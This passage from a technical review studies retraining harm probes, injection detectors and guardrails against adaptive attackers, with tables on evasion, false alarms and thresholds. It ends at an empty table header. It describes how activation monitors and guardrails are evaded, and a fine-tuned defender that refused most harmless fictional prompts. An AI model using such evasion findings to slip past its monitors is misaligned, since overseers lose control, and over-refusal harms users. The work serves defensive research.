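| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With ten attacks, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/ρ, which is 20 when ρ is 0.5, however many rewordings the developer writes. A hundred attacks reworded once each give an effective sample about five times as large as ten attacks reworded a hundred times each.

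A developer can estimate the margin of error without knowing ρ by computing one detection rate per attack and treating those rates as the data. If the eight misses fall on eight different attacks, eight of the rates are 90% and two are 100%, and the 95% margin is about 3 points. If all eight fall on one attack, that attack's rate is 20%, the others are 100%, and the margin is about 18 points. These margins are rough with only ten attacks, but they show that how precisely a score of 92 out of 100 measures the detection rate depends on how the misses are spread across attacks. In the second case, the developer also learns which attack to look at next.

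The same limit applies to families, so ten attacks that all use role play still test only one family.

### Detectors and models trained on paraphrases

The detector that Liu and colleagues built resembles a probe, but it uses the output of a separate, fixed text encoder instead of a language model's activations. The encoder turns each sentence into 2,048 numbers. Half represent the sentence alone, and half represent how much the embedding of the user's request and the surrounding document changes when the sentence is present. A small neural network, the only part that retraining changes, then classifies the sentence, and the agent never sees flagged sentences.

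The probe was retrained on a mixture of original examples and paraphrased injections, with different weights on the paraphrases in the loss. The attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rewrote each injection over six attempts, learning after each attempt whether it had worked against the defended agent. This is a much harder test than a fixed set of rewordings.

The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. "Attacks" is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. AgentDojo is the benchmark introduced earlier, and AgentDyn is a newer one with longer tasks and tools that do not appear in the training data.

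| Weight of paraphrases | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On AgentDojo, retraining on paraphrases with a weight of 5% stopped every attack, including those reworded by a rewriter not used in training, so the retrained detector did not depend on the exact training strings. Moving the original detector's threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 left attack success at 7% to 8%, so retraining did more than a modest threshold change would.

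It also made the detector remove much more harmless text. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 16 points on AgentDojo, and on AgentDyn the agent could do almost nothing. An attack will fail if the detector deletes most of what the agent reads, so the low attack success on AgentDyn is weak evidence of whether the detector can tell malicious sentences from harmless ones. The detector may have removed more harmless text because the team paraphrased only the malicious sentences. As a result, the seven styles, which include code comments and invented dialogue, appeared in the added data mostly with the malicious label.

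AgentDojo is also less independent of the training data than the other benchmark. Liu and colleagues had a language model generate that data from examples, and those examples included 5 of the 21 attack goals in the AgentDojo suites they used.

They also tried training without rewording. For each malicious sentence, a program nudged the 2,048 numbers in the direction that most increased the detector's error, by up to a quarter of their typical size. The altered numbers need not match any possible text. The results were close to those from paraphrases, although paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. At a weight of 0.01, attack success on AgentDojo was 4.2% with nudged numbers and 3.8% with paraphrases. Much of the benefit of paraphrase training may therefore come from making the detector treat a wider region around each known attack as malicious. That region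 would include close rewordings and, if wide enough, harmless sentences too.

In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to ignore injected instructions. This is further from a harm probe, since the training changed the model's own weights and nothing classifies the text. But their tests separate new wording from a new wrapper unusually well. The model solved a school maths problem and then received a malicious text, such as a false "verified" answer. An attack succeeded if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In training, the malicious text always arrived inside a retrieved document.

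| Test | Attack success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training templates, new problems | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| Held-out paraphrases | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Documents that claim more authority | 68.8% | 18.1% |
| Attacks designed around the defence | 70.0% | 23.8% |
| Malicious text in a user's follow-up message | 41.4% | 14.5% |
| Malicious text in a tool's output | 59.4% | 25.7% |
| Malicious text in another agent's message | 46.5% | 26.5% |

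In the first column, the paraphrases worked on the untrained model almost as often as the originals, so rewording had barely weakened them. After training, the paraphrases worked 16 times in 160 and the originals 10 times in 164, a difference that could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the improvement is "not exact-string memorization". They don't claim more than that because the paraphrases belong to the same three attack families as the training data, and they describe the main result as robustness to known or closely matched attacks.

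The last three rows, where only the wrapper around the malicious content changed, show why the limit matters. Attacks in a tool's output or another agent's message succeeded about four times as often as those in a retrieved document. A developer who had tested only paraphrases would have expected a success rate near 10%. Training still helped with every wrapper, so the model had not learned to distrust retrieved documents alone.

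A model trained on both retrieved documents and tool outputs did better in the two wrappers it had not seen than a model trained on documents alone. Attack success was 11.3% rather than 14.5% for follow-up messages, and 17.5% rather than 26.5% for messages from other agents. This fits the view that variety in training helps, though two wrappers are a very small sample.

An earlier set of models in the same study did worse. Six snapshots trained only against attacks in follow-up messages gave in to 18% of attacks in that form and 53% of the same attacks in retrieved documents. The published confidence intervals treat all 960 trials of each kind as independent, although related snapshots are likely to fail on similar problems. But even if each set of 960 trials counted as only 160, the number from a single snapshot, the margins of error would be about 6 and 8 points, small compared with the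 35-point gap.

### Plain requests and wrapped requests

Harm probes are similarly sensitive to wrappers. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained or obtained probes for three language models. The probes read the activation of a prompt's last token, compress it to 64 numbers and classify the result. Their training prompts were all plain, either harmful or harmless. Doda then tested the probes on harmful SorryBench requests that were not in the training data, first unchanged and then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. The last row gives false alarms on harmless XSTest prompts.

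| Share flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The requests are the same in the first two rows, so the wrapper must account for the loss of 8 to 31 points. The plain requests were new to the probes, so string memorisation cannot explain the high scores in the first row. The probes also did well on new datasets of plain requests, catching over 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench's unwrapped requests. A developer who tested only on new plain requests would not discover that the OLMo3 probe misses a third of wrapped ones.

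None of these probes was trained on attacks, so the figures describe performance before any retraining. They do not show how much retraining on a few hundred wrapped examples would narrow the gap, or whether the improvement would carry over to other templates.

Doda's results suggest that some of the gap has little to do with the training texts. Increasing the probe's size from 64 numbers to 1,024 raised detection of wrapped requests by 6 points on Llama and less than 1 on Mistral, but lowered it by 8 on OLMo3, so a larger probe did not reliably help. Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. A program could locate the original request inside the wrapper in 279 of these prompts, and in all 279 the probe's score was high at the request and low again by the last token.

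That finding is weaker than it looks, because when Doda flagged a prompt if any of its tokens scored highly, the probes caught every wrapped request but also flagged every XSTest prompt. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore no sign of harm. A statistical model of how activations change from token to token, fitted to the same plain prompts, did better. It caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. It had not been trained on attacks either, so at least some of the requests that the last-token probes missed could be detected without training on attacks. For those requests, a different way of reading the activations might help more than further retraining.

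### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin's experiment changes more than the wording or the wrapper. It uses linear probes, fitted by penalised logistic regression, and about 105,000 prompts from the 18 datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary emails and questions. The probes learn to separate all these kinds of attack from harmless text, which is a broader task than detecting harm.

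The ordinary test splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and test data. In the stricter test, Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
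| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes had never seen the texts on which they score near-perfectly in the first column, so memorising strings cannot explain those scores unless near-copies are common. The drop in the second column shows how much the scores depended on training on other texts from the same source. On Llama, a small neural network did worse than the linear probe when whole datasets were left out of training (0.841 against 0.912).

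Results varied widely around the averages. When the tested dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and 17% of the emails in another. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

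One explanation is that the probes learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets (after Fomin merged two) contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing which of these a prompt came from is enough to label it. A linear classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the source dataset correctly 89% of the time. This cannot be the only cause, though, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

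Fomin also looked for the cues themselves. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable feature. Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how well each weight survived the removal of a dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset)/(weight with all of them)

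A feature that helps on every dataset should have a retention near 1. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one half, so most of their weight came from a single dataset. That count ranges from 7 to 28 as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Deleting the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated for the loss. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. A developer could calculate the same ratio for attack families, to find the parts of a retrained probe that depend on a single family.

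The gap in AUROC may overstate how badly the probes rank prompts. Many of the held-out datasets have only one label, so Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 different probes to calculate a single AUROC. The best threshold varied widely between those probes, so a harmful prompt scored by one probe can rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The datasets also define attacks differently, and one of them includes prompts about political bias. A probe that doesn't flag such a prompt may have learned a different definition, just as a probe may be right not to flag a rewording that is no longer an attack.

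The hardest version of the test removes whole categories of attack from the training data. When only one of the two datasets of plain harmful requests, AdvBench or HarmBench, was missing, the Llama probe caught about 71% of the harmful requests (67% to 70% in other tables in the paper). When both were missing, it caught 45%, even though the training data still contained thousands of jailbreaks, injections and password attacks. For jailbreaks, accuracy was 71% with one dataset missing and 70% with the whole category missing. Training on one dataset of plain harmful requests therefore helped a good deal with the other, while training on one jailbreak dataset hardly helped with the other.

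## What repeated rounds of attack and retraining do

Fomin fitted each probe once. A developer who runs the retraining loop keeps adding attacks, so a category missing from the training data in the first round may be included by the fifth. It is less clear whether the loop also makes the probe better at catching attacks the developer hasn't added.

A direct test would retrain a linear harm probe for several rounds and score each version on attack families held out of retraining. The closest experiments each do only part of this. Checkervarty ran ten rounds but tested on held-out datasets rather than held-out attacks, and the harm probes' mean AUROC rose by only 0.012. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a harm probe refitted at every step of fine-tuning, but the monitored model changes between refits rather than the attacker. In *Obfuscated Activations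 Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues retrained monitors for over 70 rounds against an attacker with access to the model's internals, and new attacks still succeeded.

Most of the evidence on repeated rounds therefore comes from other kinds of defence, including fine-tuned language models, guardrails made of written rules, and detectors of fake social media accounts.

### Every attacker against every defender

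Suppose in each round an attacker writes 100 harmful texts, searching for ones the current probe misses. The developer keeps all 100, including those the probe catches, then retrains the probe on half and saves the other half for testing. Probe 0 is the original, probe 1 has trained on the first round's attacks, and so on. Scoring every probe on every round's test attacks gives a matrix like this one, with invented detection rates.

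| Test attacks | Probe 0 | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20% | 90% | 86% | 70% |
| Round 2 | 55% | 22% | 91% | 88% |
| Round 3 | 57% | 56% | 21% | 92% |

The diagonal shows adaptation, with each probe detecting 90% to 92% of new examples of the attacks it was just trained on. Cells to the right of the diagonal show how well later probes detect earlier attacks. Detection of the first round's attacks falls from 90% to 70%, so the probe is forgetting them.

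Cells to the left of the diagonal show how well a probe detects attacks from later rounds. The cell next to the diagonal pairs each attacker with the probe it was searching against. Detection there stays at 20% to 22%, so the third attacker evaded its probe about as often as the first did. The cells further left pair each attacker with earlier probes that it was not targeting. Probes 0 and 1 catch almost the same share of the third round's attacks (57% and 56%), so training on the first round's attacks did not improve detection of the third's.

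A developer who looked only at the diagonal would think this loop was working. If retraining had taught the probe something general about harm, detection next to the diagonal would rise with each round, and probe 1 would do better than probe 0 on the third round's attacks.

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) built a matrix of this kind for a guardrail that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. The guardrail is a language model with fixed weights, and each round revises only its written instructions. The attacker's instructions also evolve. Both sides trained on 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful goal and a harmless one in the same simulated setting. The team then ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail on those pairs.

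Averaged over all attackers, attack success fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after one revision and 32.7% after two. These averages mix past, current and future attackers, so they cannot separate adaptation from generalisation. They also come from the training pairs, and Man and colleagues warn that they do not estimate performance on new tasks. In the matrix, the team found that each new attacker raised attack success against the guardrail it was facing. They also found that no single attacker was the most successful against every guardrail, so testing with the newest attacker does not replace testing with the older ones.

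### Training against one kind of attacker

A similar matrix can compare types of attacker instead of rounds. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied neural networks that detect accounts in state-backed influence campaigns on Twitter. The attackers were simulated accounts that chose the emotion, type and timing of each post. Some started as copies of real campaign accounts, some had first learned to attract engagement, and some had first learned to evade a fixed detector. An attacker and a detector then took turns training against each other.

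The table gives macro F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1. Guessing scores about 0.5 on these balanced test sets. The last column shows scores on real accounts run by state actors absent from the training data.

| Detector trained on | Copies | Engagement-trained | Evasion-trained | Unseen state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
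| Copies | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Engagement-trained attackers | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Evasion-trained attackers | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| All types, random order | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| All types, easiest first | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Training against one type of attacker raised the detector's score on that type by an average of 0.30 compared with training on archived campaigns alone, but raised its score on the other two types by only about 0.09. A detector trained against copies hardly improved against evasion-trained attackers. These detectors had been through many rounds, so repetition alone did not make them generalise well to other types of attacker.

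Training against all the types worked better, even on state actors, which were in no detector's training data. With the same attackers, the score on unseen actors also depended on the training order. It was 0.81 with the easiest attackers first, 0.74 in random order and 0.67 with the hardest first.

### Keeping hold of old attacks

In Huang, Liu and colleagues' *RvB* (2026), the defender is a list of written rules that a language model applies to each prompt. After every round, another language model adds rules based on the attacks that got through. The team then tests the expanded list on three harmless prompts for each harmful one.

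Over four rounds, later versions of the guardrail blocked more of the earlier attacks, and false alarms stayed low. This is good evidence against forgetting. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the developer had written rules from those attacks. The saved attacks also included only those that got past the guardrail in their own round, which introduces the selection bias described earlier. A growing list of rules also has an advantage in this test, because adding a rule for a new attack leaves the old rules in place.

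A defender can also forget earlier attacks because it trains only against recent opponents. Man and colleagues favour saved attackers and guardrails that expose the other side's current weaknesses, but give every older version some chance of selection. When they trained only against the latest opponent, attack success on held-out tasks was 36.2%, compared with 31.1% for the full method. They trained each method only once, so part of this difference may be chance.

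### Gains on attacks from outside the loop

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest round-by-round improvement on held-out attacks. The defender is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, with no separate classifier. The attacker is another language model, which learns by trial and error to reword requests. It starts without examples of known attacks and gets a reward only if the defender's answer is both harmful and faithful to the original request.

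The team tested the defender on five published attack methods that it had not been trained on. They used a score that is 0 for a refusal and approaches 1 for a convincing, specific harmful answer. The mean score was 0.479 for the original model, 0.272 after one round, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three.

They also trained a defender the same way using only attacks from PAIR, one of the five methods, instead of attacks from their own attacker. Each score in the next table is the average over two sets of harmful requests.

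| Attack method | Original model | Trained on PAIR attacks | *CHASE*, round 1 | *CHASE*, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

On the four attack methods other than PAIR, training on PAIR attacks lowered the average score by about 9%, while one round of *CHASE* lowered it by about 51%. The model and training procedure were the same, so the source of the attacks mattered a great deal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the two sets of attacks may also differ in quality or in how closely they resemble the test attacks.

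The defender generalised to new attack methods but did not reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After one round, it refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions but 56% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, including 92% of those set in safe contexts such as games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that it classifies prompts by framing rather than by what the user wants. Fiction and role play are common in published attacks, so a defender that refuses prompts containing them can block several attack methods it has never seen. Attack families that researchers count as different may share these surface cues. The harmless training examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which did little to teach the model to separate fiction from harm.

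The team tested harmless prompts after the first round but not after later ones, so the later fall from 0.272 to 0.115 might reflect better recognition of harm, more refusals of anything fictional, or both.

In an outside test on prompts from JailbreakBench, Huang and colleagues' guardrail blocked 96% before the first round, which left little room for improvement, and 99% after the last. Before retraining, it had blocked none of the loop's first attacks. The JailbreakBench prompts were therefore much easier for it, and the result is weak evidence about difficult new attacks.

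### An attacker that keeps changing

A developer could retrain on a large fixed collection of attacks instead of searching for new ones each round. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *CODEL*. They fine-tuned a language model to ignore prompt injections while carrying out a user's task. In each round, a program searched for injections that still worked on the current model, prioritising those whose effects appeared late.

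When the attacker and the model both changed during training, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. With a fixed set of attacks, it fell faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, and eventually reached zero. The model had little left to learn from the fixed attacks after the third round. In the final evaluation on AgentDojo, however, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the model trained on the fixed set, compared with 4.2% against the model trained against a changing attacker.

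Much of the protection came before the rounds began. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 36.4% of the time against the untrained model, and an initial stage of fine-tuning on example responses lowered this to 14.4%. The difference between the evolving and fixed attackers was 5.5 percentage points, a useful gain but a small part of the total reduction.

A falling success rate could also mean that the attacker is poor at searching. Yang and colleagues checked this by freezing the defender and letting the attacker continue. Its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so it could learn to beat a fixed defender. The same check would help with harm probes, because if an attacker cannot improve against the original, frozen probe, its failure against a retrained one is only weak evidence that retraining made the probe more robust.

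Man and colleagues found a smaller benefit from an evolving attacker. Attack success on held-out tasks was 31.1% when they trained their guardrail against the evolving attacker and 35.8% when they trained it only against the attacker's initial version, again with one training run for each.

Earlier studies disagreed about how well training on adversarial data generalises. Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, asked people to write questions that a model would get wrong. Models trained on those questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of other tests. Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of attack and retraining on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the resulting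 examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary examples.

The two results are compatible. Wallace and colleagues updated the model that people were trying to fool, so their data covered a changing set of mistakes. Their test set was also meant to be hard, whereas Kaushik and colleagues saw the losses on data that nobody had written to fool a model. This is a reason to test a harm probe on ordinary harmful requests, as well as on attacks, after every round.

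### A fresh attacker after the last refit

By the last round of a loop, the developer has already trained the probe on the attacker's best attacks, so that attacker's failure doesn't show that a different one would fail. In a fresh-attacker test, a new attacker gets feedback and a fixed number of attempts against the final probe. The developer then gives an equally capable attacker, starting from scratch, the same number of attempts against the original probe. Without that comparison, a low success rate could reflect a weak attacker or a probe that was already difficult to beat.

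Tian and Rizoiu ran a test close to this. They froze each detector, then spent 100 iterations training a new account to evade it. The detector trained on all types of attacker missed the new accounts 18% to 23% of the time, the lowest miss rates of any detector. In the main evaluation, it had missed 15% of the adaptive accounts at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The detector therefore remained mostly effective against the new accounts, but was somewhat weaker than the main evaluation suggested. A longer search might have found more ways to evade it.

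The defender in *CODEL* shows a similar gap. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on AgentDojo, but 8.1% and 12.4% of the time on two collections of injections that adapt to the defence under test. The three other defences compared had higher attack success rates on both collections.

*FORK* tested its guardrail against a language model that had taken no part in training and that read the guardrail's messages and adapted. With the strongest guardrail model, attack success averaged 14.1% over three agents, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail. The rounds of training added little for the one agent on which Man and colleagues also tested an untrained guardrail, which had no learned instructions and a fixed rejection message. Attack success for that agent was 22.8% with the untrained guardrail and 22.1% with the trained one.

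Almost all the security in that test came from the guardrail's original instructions. The rounds of training mainly helped the agent recover after a rejection, raising the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 86.1%. They also made it safer for the guardrail to explain its rejections. With a weaker guardrail model, an untrained guardrail that gave explanations let through 39.3% of attacks, compared with 30.3% for a silent one. Training reduced the explaining version's rate to 31.1%.

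The number of attempts changes the meaning of a success rate. Huang and colleagues' final guardrail stopped the attacker on 45% of harmful requests, but the attacker had up to 30 attempts at each. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If attempts were independent, a guardrail that blocks 90% of them would let at least one of 30 through about 96% of the time. To stop the attacker on 45% of requests, it would have to block about 97.4% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from its failures and some requests are harder to disguise. Even so, the calculation shows why stopping 45% of repeated attacks is not comparable with catching 45% of a fixed list of texts. Successful attacks also took more attempts to find, with an average of 11.09 in the last round compared with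 1.50 for the baseline.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to flag story endings in which someone gets hurt, then retrained it on examples that had fooled it. People could still fool the retrained classifier, but they took about twice as long to find each new mistake. Without special tools, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

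Over repeated rounds, attacks can avoid refusals more often while drawing out less harmful answers. In *CHASE*, the share of the attacker's attempts that avoided a refusal rose from 51% in the first round to 76% in the third, while the attacker's average harmfulness score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The answers to later attacks contained less convincing and less specific harmful information. For a probe that judges requests, the equivalent check is whether the attacks that get past it still lead to harmful answers.

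*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) shows why the attacker must be capable, although the study involved no retraining. It tested a probe for high-stakes conversations that had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on held-out datasets. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the probe missed 8.0% of attempts in the first batch and 63.6% in the second half of the search, after feedback. With GPT-OSS-120B, the miss rate stayed near 4%. A developer who used only GPT-OSS-120B might have concluded that the probe was robust.

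### What should carry over to a linear probe

Refitting a probe changes only w and b, so for a given layer and pooling rule, no number of rounds can separate attacks from harmless texts better than the best choice of w and b does. By contrast, fine-tuning can change a defender's features, and a language model can apply a new written rule to unfamiliar wording. The steady gains in *CHASE* and *CODEL* are therefore the results least likely to be as large for probes, because each round could alter the model itself. Checkervarty's small gain over ten rounds is consistent with a limit on what refitting can achieve, though the gain may instead have been small because the test data were unlike the added examples.

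To estimate how close a probe is to its limit after the last round, a developer can fit a reference probe directly to one of the held-out attack families, along with harmless texts in the same wrapper, and test it on other attacks and harmless texts from that family. If the reference probe catches 95% of attacks and the retrained probe only 60% at the same false-alarm rate, the activations contain a usable signal that the retrained probe misses. If both catch 60%, another round is unlikely to help much, and the developer would do better to try another layer, another pooling rule or a different kind of monitor.

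The specialisation in *CHASE* and in the Twitter detectors is more likely to carry over to probes, because it depends on the training data as well as the defender. The benefit of training on many kinds of attack should also carry over if those kinds share something in the activations.

The earlier illustration with harm, family and string gives an idea of how many rounds a probe might need. Suppose each round adds ten attacks from a new family, and the strengths are again a = 1, g = 3 and s = 5. After K rounds, the score of an attack from an unseen family is

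1/(1 + 9/K + 25/(10K)) = 1/(1 + 11.5/K)

With the threshold at 0.5, the scores develop as follows.

| Rounds | Reworded attack | Attack from a new family | Harmless text in a known wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The probe catches reworded attacks from the first round on, but misses every new family until the twelfth round. A developer who stopped after five rounds would see excellent results on the families used in retraining, no improvement in detecting new ones, and false alarms on harmless texts in known wrappers. But the probe's scores on new families would already have risen from 0.08 to 0.30, so a developer who recorded scores as well as detections could see the progress.

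The example also shows why an active attacker might help. Once the probe catches reworded attacks from a known family, an attacker has to find another family to succeed, and the developer needs examples from new families in the training data. If every round instead added ten more attacks from the first family, the score on a new family would never exceed 0.10. The benefit depends on the attacker finding new families that leave enough harm visible in the activations, and attackers have no reason to favour such families.

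Forgetting should be easier to avoid with a probe than with a fine-tuned model. If the developer keeps all the old attacks and refits a mean-pooled probe with the usual penalty, the order in which the attacks arrived doesn't affect the final fit, so the advantage of training against the easiest attackers first should disappear. The probe can still stop detecting an old attack if newer examples outweigh it.

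The failures under fresh attack apply most directly to harm probes, because Bailey and colleagues and Blandfort and Graham attacked monitors that read activations. Their results do not rule out that retraining makes new failures rarer or harder to find. To measure that for a linear harm probe, a developer would need to give comparable fresh attackers the same number of attempts against the original probe, the retrained probe and a control probe refitted on as many ordinary harmful texts as there were attacks in the retraining data.

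## Detection at a usable false-alarm rate

A retrained probe may be harder for an attacker to beat because it detects harm better, or only because it flags more texts of every kind. Refitting can make a probe flag more without giving it any new information. Suppose a developer enters every harmful training text twice, changes nothing else and refits the probe. If the logistic formula describes the data well, the weights w stay almost the same and the bias b rises by about ln 2, or 0.69. A text that scored 0.40 now scores 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe now catches a new attack that used to score 0.40, but it also raises a false alarm on a harmless text that had the same score. Adding missed attacks without harmless texts to balance them also raises b.

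### Comparing probes at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose the old probe catches 60% of new attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages, while the retrained probe catches 80% and flags 5%. On a million harmless messages, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 50,000. If the traffic also contains 100 new attacks, the retrained probe catches 20 more of them but raises 40,000 more false alarms, or 2,000 for each extra attack caught.

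The old probe might have done as well as the retrained one with a lower threshold. Suppose that each probe's totals (the values before the sigmoid) form a bell curve for harmless messages and another of equal width for attacks. A threshold that 1% of harmless messages exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. The old probe catches 60% of attacks at that threshold, so the attacks' mean is 0.25 standard deviations higher still, or 2.58 above the harmless mean. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless mean raises false alarms to 5% and detection to 83%. For the retrained probe, the same calculation puts the two means 2.49 standard deviations apart, slightly less than the old probe's 2.58.

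| Probe | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 83% | 0.966 |
| Retrained | 56% | 80% | 0.961 |

In this example, retraining made the probe slightly worse, and the apparent 20-point gain came entirely from allowing more false alarms. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so a developer has to measure these rates.

Keeping the false-alarm rate usable means setting a new threshold for each version of the probe. The developer scores harmless texts that were not used in training, sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed, and checks the resulting false-alarm rate on a second harmless set. Harmless texts from the training data tend to score too low because the probe has already been fitted to them, so a threshold based on them would flag too much new harmless traffic.

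The sets of harmless texts also have to be large. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, a test on 1,000 texts produces about ten false alarms, give or take six, so the measured rate could be from 0.4% to 1.6%. The developer needs about 10,000 texts to measure a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision.

### Scores that shift past a fixed threshold

AUROC does not reflect a shift that moves every score below the threshold. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found something close to this in real models. They trained linear probes on six chat models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which nearly eliminated refusals, and applied the original probes to the same prompts.

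Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But at the old threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower (guessing would give 50%) in 49 of the 72 combinations. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

The team also reset the threshold using only harmless prompts, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts new to the probe, this recovered only part of the loss, raising average balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts that pass) from 60% to 71%. Actual false-alarm rates were 4% to 9%.

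In this study, the model changed while the attacks stayed the same. A retraining loop does not change the model, but each refit changes the probe's w and b. This can shift every score, so an old threshold is just as unreliable.

A threshold can also fail when the detector stays the same and the texts change. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on three fine-tuned guard models and a prompted language model, all of which detect prompt injections from text. None is a linear probe, and the study involved no retraining. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept it for other kinds of text. When the attacks were instructions hidden in documents to change how a model behaves, the prompted model usually scored them above harmless documents (AUROC 0.909) but missed 80.5% of them. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold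 could have caught more attacks within the 1% limit.

The guard models gave the attacks they missed an average score of 0.01 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every setting with enough misses to measure. The study's title refers to these low scores. They partly reflect the thresholds, because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the three thresholds were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028. The low scores still matter to a developer who plans to send borderline cases to a human reviewer, since attacks that score near zero would not look borderline.

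### Which harmless texts to use

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on one collection of harmless texts can have a rate of 20% or more on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this effect on four detectors that read a model's internals, including a linear probe. They trained the probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, then tested it on twelve families of jailbreaks not in its training data.

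The threshold was first set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions that also supplied some of the harmless training prompts. It was then reset on ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users. The table gives the linear probe's results, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Model | AUROC | Real-user messages flagged, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, reset to 5% on real users | Detection, reset to 1% on real users |
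|---|---|---|---|---|---|
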